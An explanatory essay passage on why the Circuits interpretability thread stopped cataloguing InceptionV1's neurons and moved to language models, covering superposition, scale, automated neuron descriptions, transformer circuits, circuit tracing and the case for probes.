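He also gave his reasons for studying large models. He considered them the greatest source of risk from AI in the foreseeable future, and thought that people would build them whatever Anthropic did. Large models also differed in kind from small ones. For example, some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly when the wording changed. Nobody could have studied this in smaller models, which struggled to produce coherent text.

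Olah estimated that safety researchers who relied on other people's models would be one to three years behind. A safety team at a company that trained large models might be six months to a year behind if it wasn't part of the training effort, and academic groups with a few graphics processors would be much further behind. He called playing catch-up "a losing game". By that standard, InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, was a poor subject, however much the group had learned about it.

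The group had begun to look beyond InceptionV1 before the thread ended. In March 2021, Olah and others published an article on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One of its neurons responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". CLIP could also mistake an apple for an iPod if someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. Olah suspected that some people overestimated the safety risk of this kind of error, and said he wouldn't be very surprised if the problem had a fairly easy solution. He was more interested in using a finding about a network to make a concrete prediction of its behaviour, which can give researchers more confidence that they understand the network. He had done this work at OpenAI and said it would have been impossible without access to the newest models.

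So Olah, the thread's leading author, had a new employer, a new kind of model to study and a stated reason to prefer it. This is probably the largest part of the explanation, although it is direct evidence only about him.

### Did polysemantic neurons force the change?

Another possible explanation is that the neuron-by-neuron method had reached its limit, because so many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah was worried about this, and said in the interview that nobody knew why it happened or whether it would go away in very large models. He also feared that some features might be spread so thinly over many neurons that researchers would never notice them.

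But when Wiblin asked what might make the approach fail, Olah said he was most scared of scale. He still thought it might be possible to reason carefully through circuits despite polysemantic neurons. Later he put superposition first, saying in his 2023 talk that the value of this kind of research for safety would "rise or fall" on it, because researchers who didn't understand it could never rule out unknown behaviour.

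He also said that transformers had much more superposition than vision models. The group's move to transformers was therefore a poor way to escape the problem, if that was the aim, though its members may not have known that in 2021.

Superposition better explains why nobody went back to finish the catalogue. Once researchers believed that a layer held many more features than neurons, they no longer saw completing the list of 10,000 neurons as a way to understand the network. Those who returned to InceptionV1 from 2024 onwards mostly used sparse autoencoders to look for units other than neurons.

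### A glance or several months

The time the work took depended on how well the group wanted to understand each neuron. The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors, but it took them months. If one person could study any ten neurons that thoroughly in three months, all 10,000 would take 250 years. Spending only five minutes on each neuron would take the same person about 830 hours, or 21 weeks of 40 hours.

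The researchers relied on this difference when they replied that they could usually tell at a glance what a family of neurons does, as they had with curves. On this view, the long study was optional, and few families would need one.

Curves were a favourable case, however. When neuron pictures were later tested on other people, the results were much weaker, particularly for images that were not among those that activated the neuron most. Making a catalogue at five minutes per neuron was feasible, but it would have contained an unknown number of mistakes, and finding them would have required returning to the slower methods.

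Even 250 years of work is possible for a large organization, since a thousand people could do it in three months. Olah told Wiblin in the interview that using a thousand people to audit an important network didn't seem "entirely crazy", and Wiblin suggested 10,000 or 100,000. Society already pays many people to keep the internet secure and make cars safe. But it was hard to imagine anyone paying for that effort on InceptionV1, which was no longer an important network in itself.

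The problem of scale was far worse for language models. Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, and the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Symmetry had made the curve circuit about 50 times simpler. If it simplified every part of a 100-billion-parameter model as much, the equivalent of two billion parameters would be left to explain.

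Olah gave several reasons for being more than 50% optimistic, while admitting that he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic". He thought that features often became crisper as models improved. The 2023 comparison of nine vision models gave this hope little support, since none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. He also expected researchers to find structures larger than circuits, as anatomists find tissues and organs. A researcher worried about manipulation might then find the part of a model that deals with social reasoning and study only that part. Branch specialization and weight banding were early examples of larger structures, but researchers couldn't use either to tell which part of InceptionV1 to examine for a particular fault.

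### Can a program do the describing?

Olah saw automation as a fallback and said in the interview that it wasn't his favourite option. Part of his objection was aesthetic, because he liked the idea of people understanding things. He also thought the proposals he had heard combined immature ideas about automating oversight with equally immature ideas about circuits, which gave them more ways to fail.

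Researchers have since automated several parts of the work. Hamblin and colleagues' pruning method automatically selects the connections behind a neuron's response. Sparse autoencoders find thousands of candidate features, and by 2026 researchers were using language models to describe what matched neurons respond to.

Automatic descriptions of neurons take little effort to produce, but they can be wrong. Network Dissection had labeled neurons automatically since 2017, and it gave the label "cat" to one that seemed to detect whiskers. When other researchers checked the neurons it had labeled as object detectors, they found many misses and false alarms. A fluent sentence from a language model may be harder to doubt than a single word from a fixed list, and it needs the same check against images that weren't used to produce it.

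Some of that checking has become cheap too. The 2026 study paid online workers $0.004 per rating. At that price, having five people rate 100 images for each of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons would cost $20,000. Such ratings could show whether a description fits the neuron's responses at ordinary strengths. The thread tested this by hand for only one neuron. The ratings would be less likely to reveal a rare second meaning, and they wouldn't show how the neuron is built or what later layers use it for.

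The remaining work is mostly in answering those last two questions. The researchers who studied curve detectors spent months drawing stimuli, interpreting weights, writing a copy of the circuit, and deciding which doubts were worth an experiment. A program that names neurons can replace a five-minute look at a neuron, but to replace those months of work it would have to propose explanations of this kind and design tests that could prove them wrong.

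### What moved to language models

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) opened the successor thread just over eight months after the original ended. Anthropic says on the new series' website that the Distill thread inspired it and that it builds heavily on that work. The new series kept the interactive articles and the aim of turning a trained network into something like a readable program.

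Transformers required different units of study. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Two components many layers apart can therefore be connected in effect, even though no single set of weights directly links them. Transformers also have attention heads, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1.

An induction head, one of the first mechanisms the new group described, finds an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and copies what came next. If a story has mentioned "Clara Weiss" and "Clara" comes up again, the head finds the first "Clara" and makes "Weiss" a more likely next word. Olah said in 2023 that the formation of these heads shows up as a bump in the curve of a transformer's errors during training. He also cited evidence that a more general version is responsible for much of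 a model's ability to learn from its current input. No one had linked the circuits in InceptionV1 so directly to the performance of the whole network.

The new thread soon turned to polysemantic neurons as well. Anthropic lists a June 2022 paper on a different activation function that increased the share of neurons people could understand, and an October 2023 paper that used a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. The 2022 paper on small artificial models in which superposition could be studied exactly came between these two. Neither InceptionV1 nor curve detectors appear in any of the titles listed up to March 2024.

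By 2025, the group was tracing circuits through a substitute for part of the network. Olah and Shan Carter, another author of the Distill thread, had developed the method with colleagues at Anthropic, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes it. Researchers train a second set of features to reproduce the output of the transformer's ordinary neuron layers, then follow the connections between those features instead of between the neurons.

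The substitute is never exact. Suppose a neuron layer outputs 10 for some input and the substitute outputs 9. A full replacement model passes on the 9, and such errors can build up from layer to layer. A local replacement model adds the missing 1 back as a correction for that input, so the network behaves as before, but the correction is unexplained. InceptionV1's circuit diagrams also left things out, such as the small weights and the ReLUs between layers, but nobody had calculated the resulting error for each image.

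Olah still led interpretability research at Anthropic in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits him with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open the "black box" of neural networks and understand all its pieces. Amodei acknowledges that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has influenced his view of this history.

There is a good case that the research programme moved to another kind of network. But nobody took over the original project's aim of describing all of InceptionV1, so that project did stop. Gorton and Bozoukov studied some of the network's layers with sparse autoencoders in 2024 and 2025, and Cammarata returned to the curve family as a co-author in 2026. These were separate studies, with no plan to cover the remaining neurons.

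### Doubts about complete understanding

Some interpretability researchers now put less weight on reverse engineering. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to detect one chosen property. In a hypothetical case where an activation is usually about 3 when a model gives a false answer and about 1 otherwise, a probe could flag any value above 2. This doesn't require knowing how the network computed the activation.

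Nanda wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. He still compares interpretability to biology, and hopes people can use it to examine worrying behaviour in real models and work out whether to be concerned. His approach starts with a practical problem, whereas the Circuits researchers started with a network and tried to make true statements about its parts.

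The thread's record partly supports this change of priorities. Olah acknowledged in the interview that interpretability had found things to worry about, but he didn't know of a case where researchers had then used it to fix the problem. He replied that small circuits could serve as a foundation. Mathematicians seldom write proofs in terms of axioms, but they can go back to the axioms when they disagree, and he thought researchers might similarly use circuits to check claims about larger structures.

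He also wanted to understand networks partly to find failures that nobody had thought of, since engineers can already test for the ones they anticipate. Probes have the same limit as those tests, because a probe for false answers won't reveal a different fault unless someone thinks to train a probe for it. But an incomplete reverse engineering can miss faults too. With 7,000 neurons unexplained, and features hidden in combinations of the others, the Circuits group couldn't have ruled out an unexpected behaviour in InceptionV1.

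In 2021, Olah had allowed for partial success. If researchers couldn't understand a powerful model completely, they might still understand what mattered most, such as whether it was being manipulative. If that was too hard, they might still have some chance of catching some problems and being able to start again. That last goal is close to Nanda's portfolio, and it doesn't require explaining a whole network.
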